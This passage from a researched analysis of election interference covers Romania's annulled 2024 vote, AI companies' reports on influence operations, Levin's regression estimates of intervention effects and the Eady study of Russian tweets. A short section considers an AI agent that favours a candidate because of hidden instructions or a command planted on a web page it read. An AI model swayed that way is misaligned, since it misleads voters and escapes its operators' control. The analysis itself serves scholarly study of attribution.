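The ministry's comparison with Ukraine soon looked much weaker. On 23 December Euronews (2024) relayed a report by the Romanian site Snoop.ro, in which a source at the tax authority said that the centre-right National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for the influencer campaign. The party's agency, Kensington, denied promoting Georgescu and said that someone had altered its brief on FameUp, the online marketplace where influencers took the job. The agency's hashtag had been "balance and sincerity", according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. Tracing the money therefore points to a payer who apparently didn't want the result, but it doesn't reveal who altered the brief or who wrote the comments. Those people could have been working for Russia, for Georgescu or for somebody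 else.

Another payment trail led to Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer who had worked for firms linked to cryptocurrency. TikTok confirmed that in the month before the vote he paid $381,000 to users promoting Georgescu, who declared no campaign spending. The intelligence service said Peșchir lived better than his company's business could explain, but didn't show where the money came from. The investigative site VSquare later reported that Georgescu's main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, and that nobody had yet proved Russian influence.

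TikTok's own findings also changed. On the day of the ruling, TikTok (2024) said that it had found only one network focused on Georgescu, with 78 accounts run from Romania. On 17 December it announced another, with 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, which mainly promoted the far-right party AUR and to a smaller extent Georgescu. By 7 January it had banned 27,217 accounts in that network, with an average of about three followers each. Somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post comments from these accounts, but TikTok did not know who or where that person was.

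That sequence matters for a dispute that reached the US Congress. In the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), Republican staff argued that TikTok's internal documents undermined the claim that Russia had interfered. In letters dated 7 and 13 December 2024, TikTok had told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a 25,000-account network associated with Georgescu's campaign. But TikTok wrote those letters before it found the Turkish network. The later discovery doesn't vindicate Romanian intelligence either, because that network mainly served a different beneficiary and nobody has shown that the two networks were the same. According to *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026), Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, replied that Russian meddling went beyond a single platform.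 He has a point, since TikTok's failure to find a Russian network promoting Georgescu on its own platform is weak evidence about Facebook. TikTok had also found some Russian activity, removing 11 accounts in November 2024 that targeted Romanian and Moldovan audiences and that it believed were tied to the Russian outlet Sputnik.

Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports that in September 2025, after further investigation by prosecutors, general prosecutor Alex Florența concluded that Russia had orchestrated a large-scale campaign to influence the election. The Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania’s annulled election* reports that his office described four advertising companies that built an audience through more than 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content and cloned news sites,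 then directed it towards Georgescu close to polling day. This is the most detailed public case for Russian involvement. None of the intelligence notes described above had mentioned those companies.

No court has yet settled who ran the online campaign. In August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to begin, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (2026). They are charged with acting against the constitutional order, so a verdict might not establish who ran the TikTok campaign. President Dan promised a full report on the annulment, first for January 2026 and then for April. None had appeared by the second anniversary of the annulment, on 6 December, according to the headline of Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).

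In November 2026 the presidency conceded that the court's evidence had been "incomplete" because there was too little time to verify it, but said later checks had confirmed the indications. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026) lists the three grounds the presidency gave for the decision: opaque use of social media algorithms and funding, unlabelled election advertising, and a candidate who declared no spending despite heavy exposure. None of these depends on knowing which country, if any, was behind the campaign. A court with only days to decide can sensibly rely on rule violations it can document. Whether those violations justified cancelling the election is a separate question, and Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the same court, calls the decision a black stain on its history in *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (Novacovici and Hera,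 2026).

If the judges had waited another month, they would have had better evidence, but not enough to settle the case. They would have seen reports that a Romanian party paid for the supposedly Russian-style campaign, which weakens the argument for a foreign operation. They would also have known that a large fake network existed after all.

### What an AI company can see

A social media platform sees the finished post and the account that published it. The company whose model wrote the post also sees the operator's request, including the language he typed in, the drafts he rejected and the other tasks he gave the chatbot. For example, the Burke Institute's promoters asked ChatGPT to remove traces of Russian from their posts, which readers could not have known from the posts themselves. OpenAI observed in October 2024 that operators mostly use its models after they have set up email and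 social media accounts but before they publish. Its investigators can match text from a customer's account with posts that later appear online, then search his other requests for signs of who employs him.

Google can draw on evidence from its email and video services as well as its chatbot. In January 2025 its threat intelligence group described how government-backed groups that it already tracked were using its Gemini model. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operators. Investigators who start from groups they already track find those groups more easily than new ones.

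An AI company that can read every request an operation sends to its model may still be unable to identify the client. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake personas for several customers. The service also used Claude to decide when an account should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic thought the work was consistent with state-backed campaigns, but did not confirm that a state was involved.

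AI companies have a poorer view of what happens after publication. To rate how far an operation spread, OpenAI has used the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020 before he joined the company. It has six categories:

1. the operation stays in one community on one platform;
2. it reaches either several communities on one platform or one community on each of several platforms;
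3. it reaches several communities on several platforms;
4. mainstream media outside social media repeat it uncritically;
5. celebrities or other prominent people amplify it;
6. it provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

In OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, none of the five operations rated above category two. The scale is useful because outsiders can check most of it, but it measures spread and reaction rather than changed opinions. Reactions from the authorities also count, so if there was a foreign operation in Romania, the annulment alone would put it in category six, even if it won Georgescu no votes.

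Because each company decides which cases to publish, a rise in reported operations could mean more misuse or more investigators. Companies may also have a stake in what they report on. OpenAI depends on data centres, and one of the operations it chose to publicise spread posts against them. But it reported that most of those posts drew little or no engagement, which counts against the suspicion that it was exaggerating a foreign threat.

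### Which model, whose instruction, and was there one?

With a human author, investigators can usually assume that somebody meant the text to be written. AI splits that assumption into three questions.

The first question is which model produced the text. A company can check its own records, while outsiders depend on detectors, which are less reliable. The answer may differ within one operation, as it did between the Burke Institute's posts and its articles. Even knowing the model for certain doesn't show who used it, because people in many countries use the same models.

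To work out who instructed the AI, investigators need the same kinds of evidence as in any other attribution case. A log ties the request to a customer's account, but somebody may have stolen or resold that account, and a genuine customer may be a contractor working for someone else. AI agents complicate attribution further because the operator may have set only the goal and never read the individual posts.

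The hardest thing to establish is that nobody instructed the AI to act as it did. An agent that starts favouring a candidate could be following the company's hidden instructions, a pattern from its training, or a command that someone planted on a web page it read. An innocent-looking request from the user rules out only the user as the source, so an investigator would still have to rule out each of these before concluding that the system acted on its own.

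### The charge that attribution is political

People embarrassed by an attribution often call it political, and sometimes they are right. On 16 July 2026, the White House released documents on the 2020 US election, and President Trump alleged that intelligence officials had hidden the scale of China's activity from him and Congress.

The official assessment of the 2020 US election stated with high confidence that China had considered trying to change the outcome but had not done so. The national intelligence officer for cyber dissented, holding with moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements. According to Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026), in *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove*, the two sides disagreed partly about how to classify the same Chinese activity, which looked modest next to Russia's.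 Even the dissenters had no information that China had tried to interfere with the voting process.

A cover-up would normally suppress a dissent like this. In CSIS's *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*, Emily Harding describes how the two sides argued over wording in 30 pages of emails until the dissenters decided to publish their own memo. She also defends the FBI's recall of a report that China had made fake driving licences so that tens of thousands of people could vote for Joe Biden. Its source was a defector who had heard a rumour from a friend, who had supposedly heard it from a Communist Party official. The recall was not unusual, since the FBI recalled more than 1,000 reports between 2019 and 2025.

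The complaint is partly justified. An intelligence ombudsman's review found inconsistent standards, resistance to alternative analysis, and attempts at politicisation "from above and below". These findings are a reason to distrust the process, but they don't show that the analysts were wrong about China.

Bower and colleagues argue that the White House itself politicised intelligence by releasing selected documents and presenting raw reports, which may not have been corroborated, as finished judgements. One CIA summary contained no analysis, only reporting that supported the president's claims, and its author and date were blacked out. One of the article's writers is a former CIA analyst, so Trump's supporters may discount the article, but anyone can check the documents for the features it describes.

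The political pressure also affects how future operations are attributed. Bower and colleagues write that the administration had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' centre for foreign influence, and that at least 21 senior analysts lost their jobs in June 2026. The federal government therefore went into the midterms with fewer people who could attribute an operation or object when a colleague attributed one wrongly.

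## How much have secret interventions changed election results?

The most systematic estimate comes from PEIG, Levin's dataset of American and Soviet or Russian election interventions. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), Levin estimated that an intervention shifted the vote by about three percentage points toward the side it was meant to help. His estimate for secret interventions, the closest historical parallel to covert AI influence, is lower and much less certain.

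### How the estimate works

Levin used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. His outcome is the vote share of the incumbent's party or, in presidential elections, of its candidate:

incumbent's vote share = a + b × intervention + c × previous vote share + d × economic growth + other predictors + error

"Intervention" is +1 if a great power helped the incumbent, −1 if it helped a challenger, and 0 if Levin knew of no intervention. The number b is the estimated effect. If b is 3, an incumbent with foreign help gets three points more than a similar incumbent without it, and an incumbent whose challenger has foreign help gets three points less.

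The other terms predict how the incumbent would have done without an intervention. Levin took them from earlier research on how voters reward governments for the economy. An incumbent who won ten points more last time tends to win about 3.7 points more this time, and economic growth also helps. The remaining predictors include the number of parties, the country's wealth and openness to trade, its region, and whether a sitting president is running again. The constant a is a starting level, and the error covers whatever the predictors miss, such as a scandal or a gifted speaker. All the terms except the error account for only about 55% of the variation in incumbents' vote shares.

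Using a single b for both directions assumes that challengers and incumbents benefit equally from help. Levin (2014) tested this in his dissertation, *'George Washington Must Go'*. Challengers seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the difference disappeared when he excluded elections with significant fraud.

The main result, from 698 elections in 121 countries, is an effect of 3.19 points. Its standard error of 1.23 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 5.6 points. The effect was 2.98 points when Levin compared only elections within the same country, and 3.41 points with a different set of predictors.

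Levin calculates that moving three percentage points of the vote from winner to loser would have changed the result in seven of the 14 US presidential elections from 1960 onwards, if the swing states had moved too. In a simpler version of his model, an intervention helps an incumbent about as much as eight extra percentage points of economic growth.

The average includes some interventions that seem to have backfired. In his dissertation, Levin separately analysed founding elections, which he defined as those in countries with no competitive national election in the previous six years. He had to drop the previous vote as a predictor, which increased the sample to 839 elections. Foreign help appeared to reduce the favoured side's vote share by 6.7 percentage points in founding elections and raise it by 3.2 points in others. *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, a summary of Levin's later book by the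 university institute IERES, describes meddling in founding elections as usually ineffective, if not counterproductive.

### Secret help looks weaker, but is it?

Levin then replaced the single intervention term with separate terms for open, secret and mixed interventions. The intervals below are calculated from his estimates and standard errors. The matched sample keeps only 139 elections that resemble one another more closely.

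| Type of intervention | All 698 elections: effect (standard error) | 95% interval | Matched sample: effect (standard error) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5.42 (2.28) | 1.0 to 9.9 | 5.26 (2.68) | 0.0 to 10.5 |
| Secret | 2.26 (1.43) | −0.5 to 5.0 | 3.17 (1.49) | 0.2 to 6.1 |
| Mixed | −10.13 (6.10) | −22.1 to 1.8 | −8.29 (7.12) | −22.2 to 5.7 |

The interval for secret interventions in the full sample includes zero, so that result is consistent with no average effect. The interval narrowly excludes zero in the matched sample and in one version with the other set of predictors (2.56 points, standard error 1.29). Most of the evidence points to a positive effect of two or three points, but whether the interval excludes zero depends on the model.

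Levin concludes that open interventions are "significantly more effective" than secret ones. He tests whether each effect differs from zero but doesn't report a test of whether they differ from each other. The gap in the full sample is 3.17 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 8.4. The widest gap in the article, about four points in one matched model, also has an interval that includes zero. Open interventions may well be more effective, but these data don't establish it.

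The result for open interventions also depends on how Levin classifies the mixed cases. When he counted them as open, the effect fell to 4.38 points, with a standard error of 2.38. He marks this as significant at the 5% level, but the printed figures give a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 9.0, which includes zero.

Levin plausibly suggests that secret help might be weaker because a government has to keep it small to stay hidden, and may give too little. With a public threat or promise, a government can reach every voter and offer more than any local politician could. The limit on secret help could be looser for AI, since a thousand posts cost barely more than a hundred, although more posts also give investigators more to find.

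Cold War results may not apply to later periods. In one version of the model in Levin's dissertation, the effect of secret interventions shrank by about 0.23 points a year, which would add up to seven points over three decades. The interval for that decline just includes zero, and Levin concluded that there was no robust trend. He also estimated the effects for each power separately and found that secret American interventions gained 2.58 points and secret Soviet or Russian ones 0.46, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the American interventions were more effective.

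### Did Soviet help keep Willy Brandt in office?

Levin also used the model to estimate what would have happened in particular elections without an intervention. In West Germany in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly helped Chancellor Willy Brandt's Social Democrats, who won 45.8% of the vote. Levin computed the model's predictions for that election with and without the intervention. He subtracted the difference from the real result and estimated that the party would have won 43.6% without Soviet help.

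Both predictions use the same figures for West Germany's growth, previous vote and number of parties, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the average effect of secret interventions, about 2.2 points. The calculation does not depend on what the Soviet Union did in 1972 or how West Germans reacted to it.

Levin then converted votes into seats, assuming that most of the lost votes would have gone to the rival Christian Democrats. Brandt's party had beaten them by 230 seats to 225. Levin estimates that without Soviet help it would have lost by 216 to 236, in which case Brandt would probably not have remained chancellor.

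Even if the vote estimate were exactly right, that last step is doubtful. The only other party in parliament was the Free Democrats, Brandt's coalition partner. In Levin's alternative result, they would have had the remaining 44 of the 496 seats, and the coalition would still have held a majority, with 260 seats. Levin acknowledges in a note to his dissertation that the Free Democrats could have stayed with Brandt, but argues that the largest party usually takes power. He also mentions that the previous election, in 1969, was an exception.

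The vote estimate is very uncertain. Across the interval for secret interventions, Brandt's party would have won between 40.8% and 46.3% without Soviet help, and the higher figure is better than its real result. This range also describes only the average effect. If half of all secret interventions gained 4.5 points and the other half gained nothing, the average would be about right, but nobody could tell from it which half West Germany belonged to.

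The same method is more convincing when the result wasn't close. Levin estimates that secret Soviet help saved Indira Gandhi's Congress party about 11 seats in India's 1977 election, but the party lost more than 150. The help would have had to be many times more effective than average to keep her in power. In Israel's closer 1992 election, Levin estimates that open American pressure cost Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir's party five or six seats, and the left-wing opposition won a majority of one. The estimate makes it plausible that the pressure changed the outcome, but can't prove it, for the same reason as in Brandt's case.

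Researchers need evidence from a specific election to learn how interference affected it. Levin's later book includes studies of Israel in 1992, West Germany in 1953 and the United States in 2016, according to a review published by the LSE. He told the HKU Bulletin that leaked documents swung the 2016 election to Donald Trump, citing surveys in which people who had looked at the documents on WikiLeaks were more likely to vote for Trump. But people who already disliked Hillary Clinton had more reason to look for her campaign's emails, so this comparison has selection bias.

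### Did the powers pick sides that were going to do well anyway?

Great powers don't intervene in elections at random. Suppose secret help never won any votes, but a government gave it only to incumbents who were about to beat the model's prediction by three points, perhaps because the prime minister was popular. The regression would still show a three-point effect, because popularity isn't one of its predictors.

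Levin argues that interventions should cluster in close races. A foreign power has little reason to spend money on a hopeless candidate, and a candidate who expects to win has little reason to become indebted to a foreign government. Before Venezuela's 1958 election, for example, one candidate turned down help from the United States because he was confident of winning. Interventions in close races are more likely to change who wins, but that doesn't guarantee that the model predicts those races correctly.

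To check, Levin used coarsened exact matching, which sorts elections into broad groups by features such as economic growth before the vote. It keeps only the groups that contain elections both with and without an intervention. This left 139 elections in 68 countries. The imbalance between elections with and without interventions fell from 0.62 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 (perfectly similar) to 1 (completely different). The overall effect rose slightly, to 3.52 points, whereas one would expect it to fall if easy wins had inflated it.

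Researchers have checked this technique against a known answer at least once. *Looking for twins* describes data on a job-training programme whose true effect on earnings was known from a randomised experiment. Matching followed by a regression came closer to that answer than a regression alone. But matching can adjust only for things that somebody measured. A party leader may know from private polls that voters are about to turn against the government, and tell a foreign ambassador. If the growth figures or the last election result don't reflect that knowledge, matching can't remove its influence.

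Levin's own explanation of the mixed cases suggests that this is a real problem. The estimated effect of combining open and secret help was a ten-point loss for the favoured side. Levin suggests that these candidates were unusually weak to begin with. Boris Yeltsin, for example, had 8% in the polls before the massive American effort to re-elect him as Russian president in 1996. If a candidate's weakness can lower one estimate that much, a candidate's strength could raise another.

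The comparison between open and secret help is especially vulnerable to bias. In Levin's theory, a power intervenes openly when its local partner says voters will respond well, and secretly when the partner fears a backlash. If so, open interventions would take place in friendlier countries, and the gap between the two estimates would partly reflect voters' attitudes instead of the effect of secrecy.

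### What do the undiscovered cases do to the estimate?

Levin's model counts any election with a secret intervention he missed as an election without one. He argues in his dissertation that this makes the two groups look more alike, so the estimated effect is too small. That is true if discovery is random, but not if whether an operation succeeded affects its chance of being discovered.

Suppose 70 of 700 elections involved secret help for the incumbent. The help gained the incumbent six points in 35 of them and nothing in the other 35, so its true average effect is three points. Researchers discover 40 of the 70 and compare them with the other 660 elections, 30 of which also had secret help.

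- If they find 20 of each kind, the discovered cases average 3.0 points. The hidden ones raise the comparison group by 0.14, and the estimate is 2.9.
- If successes are easier to find and they discover 30 successes and 10 failures, the estimate is 4.5.
- If failures are easier to find and they discover 10 successes and 30 failures, the estimate is 1.3.

Missing almost half the cases at random barely matters, while missing them selectively makes the estimate wrong by half or more.

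Levin's best reply is that neither the American nor the Soviet government fully controlled which operations became public. He learned of the failed Soviet effort in India from Mitrokhin's smuggled KGB notes. A Senate investigation exposed a failed American operation in Iran's 1980 election. A former CIA officer described another, in Indonesia in 1955, in memoirs the agency hadn't authorised. These examples show that the dataset includes some failures, but not whether failures were as likely to be included as successes. A retired officer may also remember his operations as more effective than they were.

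He also ran a simulation in which he dropped up to about 5% of the known secret interventions, in every possible combination, and re-estimated the model roughly 60,000 times with each of his two sets of predictors. On average, the results hardly changed. But 5% is only about four cases, and the later update of the dataset suggests that the first version may have missed more. Averaging over every combination also amounts to assuming that cases go missing at random, which is the harmless situation in the example above.

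Secret operations can also distort estimates of how well open interventions work. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) argues that governments sometimes take a public step they expect to be useless so that people will credit it with what a secret operation achieved. Its example is Guatemala in 1954, where the Eisenhower administration imposed embargoes and lodged diplomatic protests while the CIA organised the overthrow of the president.

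Their mathematical model predicts that when secrets rarely come out, governments tend to combine open and secret action, and researchers will overestimate the effect of the open part. When secrets often come out, governments tend to use one or the other, and researchers will underestimate the effect of open action. The model is about foreign policy in general, but it also applies to Levin's elections, which they did not re-analyse. Levin knew of secret components in only ten of his 42 open interventions. If some of the other 32 also had one, part of the 5.42 points came from secret action. Researchers could make the same mistake today if a campaign ran labelled AI advertisements and a network of secret AI accounts at the same time.

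### Very different acts count the same

Levin's coding assigns a value of 1 to both a small payment to a party and a months-long national campaign. He considered scaling interventions by their cost, but many of the sums are still classified, and some CIA officers stretched their budgets by changing money on the black market. Other forms of help have no obvious price. Before West Germany's 1953 election, for instance, the United States helped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer by agreeing to release war criminals.

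Because of this, b reflects the average mixture of acts the two powers happened to use. It doesn't measure how much more a larger operation would achieve, which is what people most want to know about AI.

Levin tried to separate the methods and found nothing significant, mainly because each group was small. He had only 14 known cases of "dirty tricks", such as forged documents meant to discredit a candidate, and in 58% of them the same power had also secretly funded the other side. Many AI operations, including the invented hospital story in Harwick, resemble dirty tricks more than party funding, so the historical record provides no usable estimate for the method closest to them.

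Dividing the interventions into two broader groups gave a clearer result. Acts that directly helped a campaign gained the favored side roughly 1.5 to 2 points, while acts that changed the conditions of the election, such as foreign aid or a public threat, gained it somewhat more. Propaganda is a form of campaign help, so if the difference is real, it is another reason to expect AI-written propaganda to have a smaller effect than the average intervention.

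Levin also compared his data with a broader measure of secret influence by Berger and colleagues (2013), which combines some election operations with coups and efforts to keep friendly governments in power. Using that measure in the same regression, he found an effect of 2.28 points with a standard error of 2.31, from 463 elections. He concludes that different kinds of influence have different effects and that researchers shouldn't combine them. The advice is sensible, but these results support it only weakly, because his own estimate of 3.19 is well within the 95% confidence interval of −2.3 to 6.8, and 2.28 is almost identical to his estimate for secret election interventions.

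### What would a similar regression on AI need?

Researchers would first need a sample of elections that had all been checked for AI influence by the same procedure. They would also need to know which side each case helped. That is easy when sixty accounts attack Ortiz, but much harder when a chatbot nudges Democrats and Republicans each towards their own party, because the effect can't be coded as +1 for one side or −1 for the other.

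Levin's coding would also have to change, because a handful of fake accounts and a chatbot that millions of voters consult shouldn't both be coded as 1. The AI variable should combine the direction and strength of the influence with exposure, for example by multiplying a chatbot's slant by the share of voters who asked it about the election. Companies rarely publish the usage data needed to calculate that share for a single country in the weeks before a vote.

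The biggest obstacle is finding a comparison group. Levin could compare elections with a known intervention to hundreds with no known intervention. The leading chatbots became available in many countries at around the same time, so a slant in one of them would affect many elections at once. Comparing those elections with earlier ones would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed, such as the inflation that hurt incumbents in many countries after the pandemic. Comparing countries by how much people use each chatbot would help, but countries where people use AI heavily also differ from others in wealth, age and education.

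There are also too few suitable cases to estimate how much AI operations change election results. Most of the AI operations that companies have exposed either took no side in a particular national election or reached very few people, and others may stay secret for years. Levin started with 75 known secret interventions over 55 years, many of them funded by a superpower, and he still couldn't rule out zero effect in his main estimate. If AI operations move fewer votes than those interventions did, researchers will need data from many more elections to detect an effect.

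## Does reaching many people online mean changing their votes?

Besides comparing whole elections, researchers can follow individual voters, record which propaganda reached their feeds, and check whether those who received more of it changed their minds more. The best-measured case is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. A Senate committee concluded that the agency wanted to help Donald Trump, to divide Americans, or both. People wrote these posts, but measuring the effect of AI-written posts raises the same problems.

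### What the announced totals counted

In late 2017 the platforms gave Congress figures for the agency's reach. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts could have reached 126 million people over two years, and its lawyer added about 20 million on Instagram, Fortune (2017) reported. According to Fortune, he also said that the company's estimates came from modelling, not actual counts. Twitter reported 288 million views in two and a half months. A few months later, Twitter (2018) announced that it had notified about 1.4 million Americans who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by following one or liking a post.

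The two Twitter figures differ by a factor of about 200 because the larger one counts every view, including repeated views by the same user, while the 1.4 million covers only users who reacted to a post. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many people could have seen the posts. In its survey panel, 63% of Twitter users could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election. Applied to the roughly 51 million American adults who used Twitter, that share gives 32 million people. Facebook had roughly 3.5 times as many American users, so the agency reached a similar share of users on both platforms.

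Even a good estimate of reach is weak evidence of persuasion. Like the categories of the Breakout Scale, it describes where the posts went. It counts somebody who scrolled past one post in two years the same as somebody who read dozens a day or somebody who had already decided how to vote. Many of the posts also weren't about the election. Twitter found that the accounts it then attributed to the agency had posted 175,993 tweets in the period it investigated, and that only about 8.4% were election-related.

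### Who received the posts

Eady and colleagues could study individual voters because researchers at New York University happened to be surveying 1,496 Twitter users before anyone knew about the Russian campaign. These users had agreed to share their account names. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election whether they had voted and for whom.

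To calculate exposure, the team listed every account each respondent followed and collected everything those accounts had posted or retweeted, 1.2 billion tweets in all. They then searched this collection for posts by the accounts that Twitter later identified as the agency's. Including retweets was essential because, by election day, 75–80% of exposures came from ordinary accounts that had retweeted a foreign post, rather than from respondents following the foreign accounts directly.

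This method measures what people could have seen, not what they actually saw. In Hendrix's interview *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (2023), the study's co-author Joshua Tucker explains the difference with two imaginary users. One follows ten accounts and checks Twitter every day, so he sees everything they post. The other follows 10,000 accounts and looks once a month, so he sees very little of it.

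About 70% of respondents had at least one post from a foreign campaign in their timelines, counting smaller efforts from China, Iran and Venezuela. But the Russian posts went overwhelmingly to a few people. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the study's totals of about 787,000 foreign posts across all timelines, 86% of them Russian.

| Respondents | Number of people | Share of Russian exposures | Russian posts per person in eight months |
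|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | about 10 |

The top group had around 140 Russian posts a day in their timelines. They presumably followed very many accounts and missed most of what those accounts posted. News and politicians' posts also went disproportionately to heavy users, but much less so. The most exposed 1% received 24% of the exposures to news posts and 37% of the exposures to politicians' posts.

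In the last month of the campaign, respondents had on average about four Russian posts a day in their timelines, against 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The median for Russian posts was zero, so at least half the respondents had none. People who called themselves strong Republicans, among whom a campaign to elect Trump had few votes to gain, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

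### Did opinions or votes change?

Eady and colleagues compared each person's later answers with the same person's earlier ones. In simplified form, their model is:

last answer − first answer = a + b × log(Russian posts + 1) + error

b would be positive if people with more Russian posts moved further towards Trump. The logarithm makes a rise from 10 posts to 100 count about as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000, which stops the 15 heaviest recipients from completely dominating the result. The team also ran a version that recorded only whether a person had any Russian posts. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of anything that shifts all of that person's answers equally, such as a lifelong dislike of Democrats.

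The respondents had given their positions on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, and on a general left–right scale. They had also placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, so the researchers could check whether people came to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for the perceived gap between the candidates. Only two individual estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither suggested that Russian posts made the candidates seem further apart.

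The team also used equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is fairly loose. In a field experiment the paper cites, targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, so Russian posts could have been nearly 20 times as effective without exceeding the limit.

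The team used the model to predict how respondents' votes would have changed with the Russian posts they received and with none. The difference was −0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, gave −0.4. The best guess is therefore that the posts did not help Trump, but the data are compatible with a gain of up to about three quarters of a point among Twitter users.

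Could a gain of that size have decided the election? Eady and colleagues compare their result with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. They write that the predicted gain was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, but the interval they print puts that limit at 0.78, just above the margin. The comparison also needs two adjustments. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a gain of 0.78 points from switchers would move it by 1.56. On the other hand, only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the same was true of Wisconsin's voters, and the posts affected nobody else, the statewide margin would have moved by about 0.33 points. That is less than half of what Clinton needed there. (Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, but Trump could have lost it and still become president.)

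This calculation assumes that the posts worked no better in Wisconsin than elsewhere. It also relies on the interval, which accounts for chance variation but not selection bias. People choose whom to follow, and those whose timelines contained many Russian posts may have been changing their views for other reasons. Eady and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect.

The way the researchers coded votes creates another difficulty, because somebody who already preferred Trump in April could only stay with him or move away. Strong Republicans received far more Russian posts, so the people who received the most could seem to move towards Clinton even if the posts had no effect. This may explain why the estimates are slightly negative. The researchers checked by predicting the final vote from both exposure and April preference, and the results were essentially the same.

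An earlier study also found no effect, but with much weaker data. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017, a year after the election. The six outcomes included feelings about the other party and views on policy, but not votes. Only 44 people in the main analysis had interacted with the agency's accounts for the first time between the two surveys. A simple comparison with the 1,106 who had not would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3 standard deviations, so it could miss a sizeable effect. A longer analysis covered 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, but it could test only whether their position on a left–right scale had changed.

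Bail and colleagues also lacked the retweets, because Twitter had deleted them along with the original posts. They argued that this was unlikely to matter, partly because retweets were much less common than mentions. But in the 2016 study, foreign posts reached people mainly through retweets, so many of the people Bail and colleagues counted as unexposed may have seen some of those posts.

### The objections

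Many readers took the 2023 study as proof that Russian interference had failed altogether. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the commentator Glenn Greenwald used it to dismiss years of reporting on Russia and the election as a conspiracy theory. The Intercept's headline, *Those Russian Twitter Bots Didn’t Do $#!% in 2016, Says New Study*, overstates the evidence, though the article does mention that the researchers hadn't examined Facebook, Instagram or hacked documents. Even the university centre behind the study overstated the result, writing on its web page that the Russian posts "didn't change attitudes or voting behavior", whereas Eady and colleagues reported only that they found no evidence of a meaningful relationship.

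Other critics said the team had picked the wrong platform. According to CJR, Jack Holmes of Esquire compared it to studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi. Tucker replied to Hendrix that his team had no comparable data from Facebook and claimed nothing about it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but Tucker is also conceding that its findings don't cover Facebook. Facebook had more users, and the agency could use advertisements and groups there, so the Twitter result is at most a reason to expect a small effect.

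Relying on potential viewing is less damaging than it first appears. Tucker argues that it gives a ceiling on exposure and probably still distinguishes people who saw many Russian posts from people who saw none. Posts that nobody read can't have changed the election, but counting them dilutes the estimate, so the effect on people who did read the posts could have been larger than the estimated average.

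The researchers also relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, which Twitter had to correct. According to Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019), the company had wrongly connected 228 of the 3,841 accounts on an earlier version (6%) to Russia and now linked them to Venezuela. The study would count any Russian accounts that Twitter never found as ordinary users, just as Levin's dataset counts undiscovered interventions as zeros.

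The study's omission of hacked documents is a more serious gap. Russia also stole Democratic emails, which then appeared in the news for weeks. Tucker treats this as a separate question and refers to Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who has argued that the leaks changed what the press covered. His team's method would be of little use for studying the leaks because it compares people who received more propaganda with people who received less, and a story that leads the national news reaches nearly everyone.

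The same limitation applies to tweets that journalists quoted. Tucker suggests comparing any story that quoted them with all the other news people saw during the campaign. That comparison makes a large effect from one story seem less likely, but he doesn't claim to have measured the effect.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come after people discovered it, by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of talk about Russia swinging the 2016 election could have made it easier for Trump's supporters to believe that someone had stolen the 2020 election. Tucker calls this speculation, and doubts that Russia planned it. If the speculation is right, people who exaggerate the power of a covert campaign add to its effect.

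### Would this work for chatbots?

The method needs almost no change for AI-run accounts on a public platform. Researchers must recruit a panel before the campaign, save the feeds before the platform deletes anything, and later get a list of the accounts involved.

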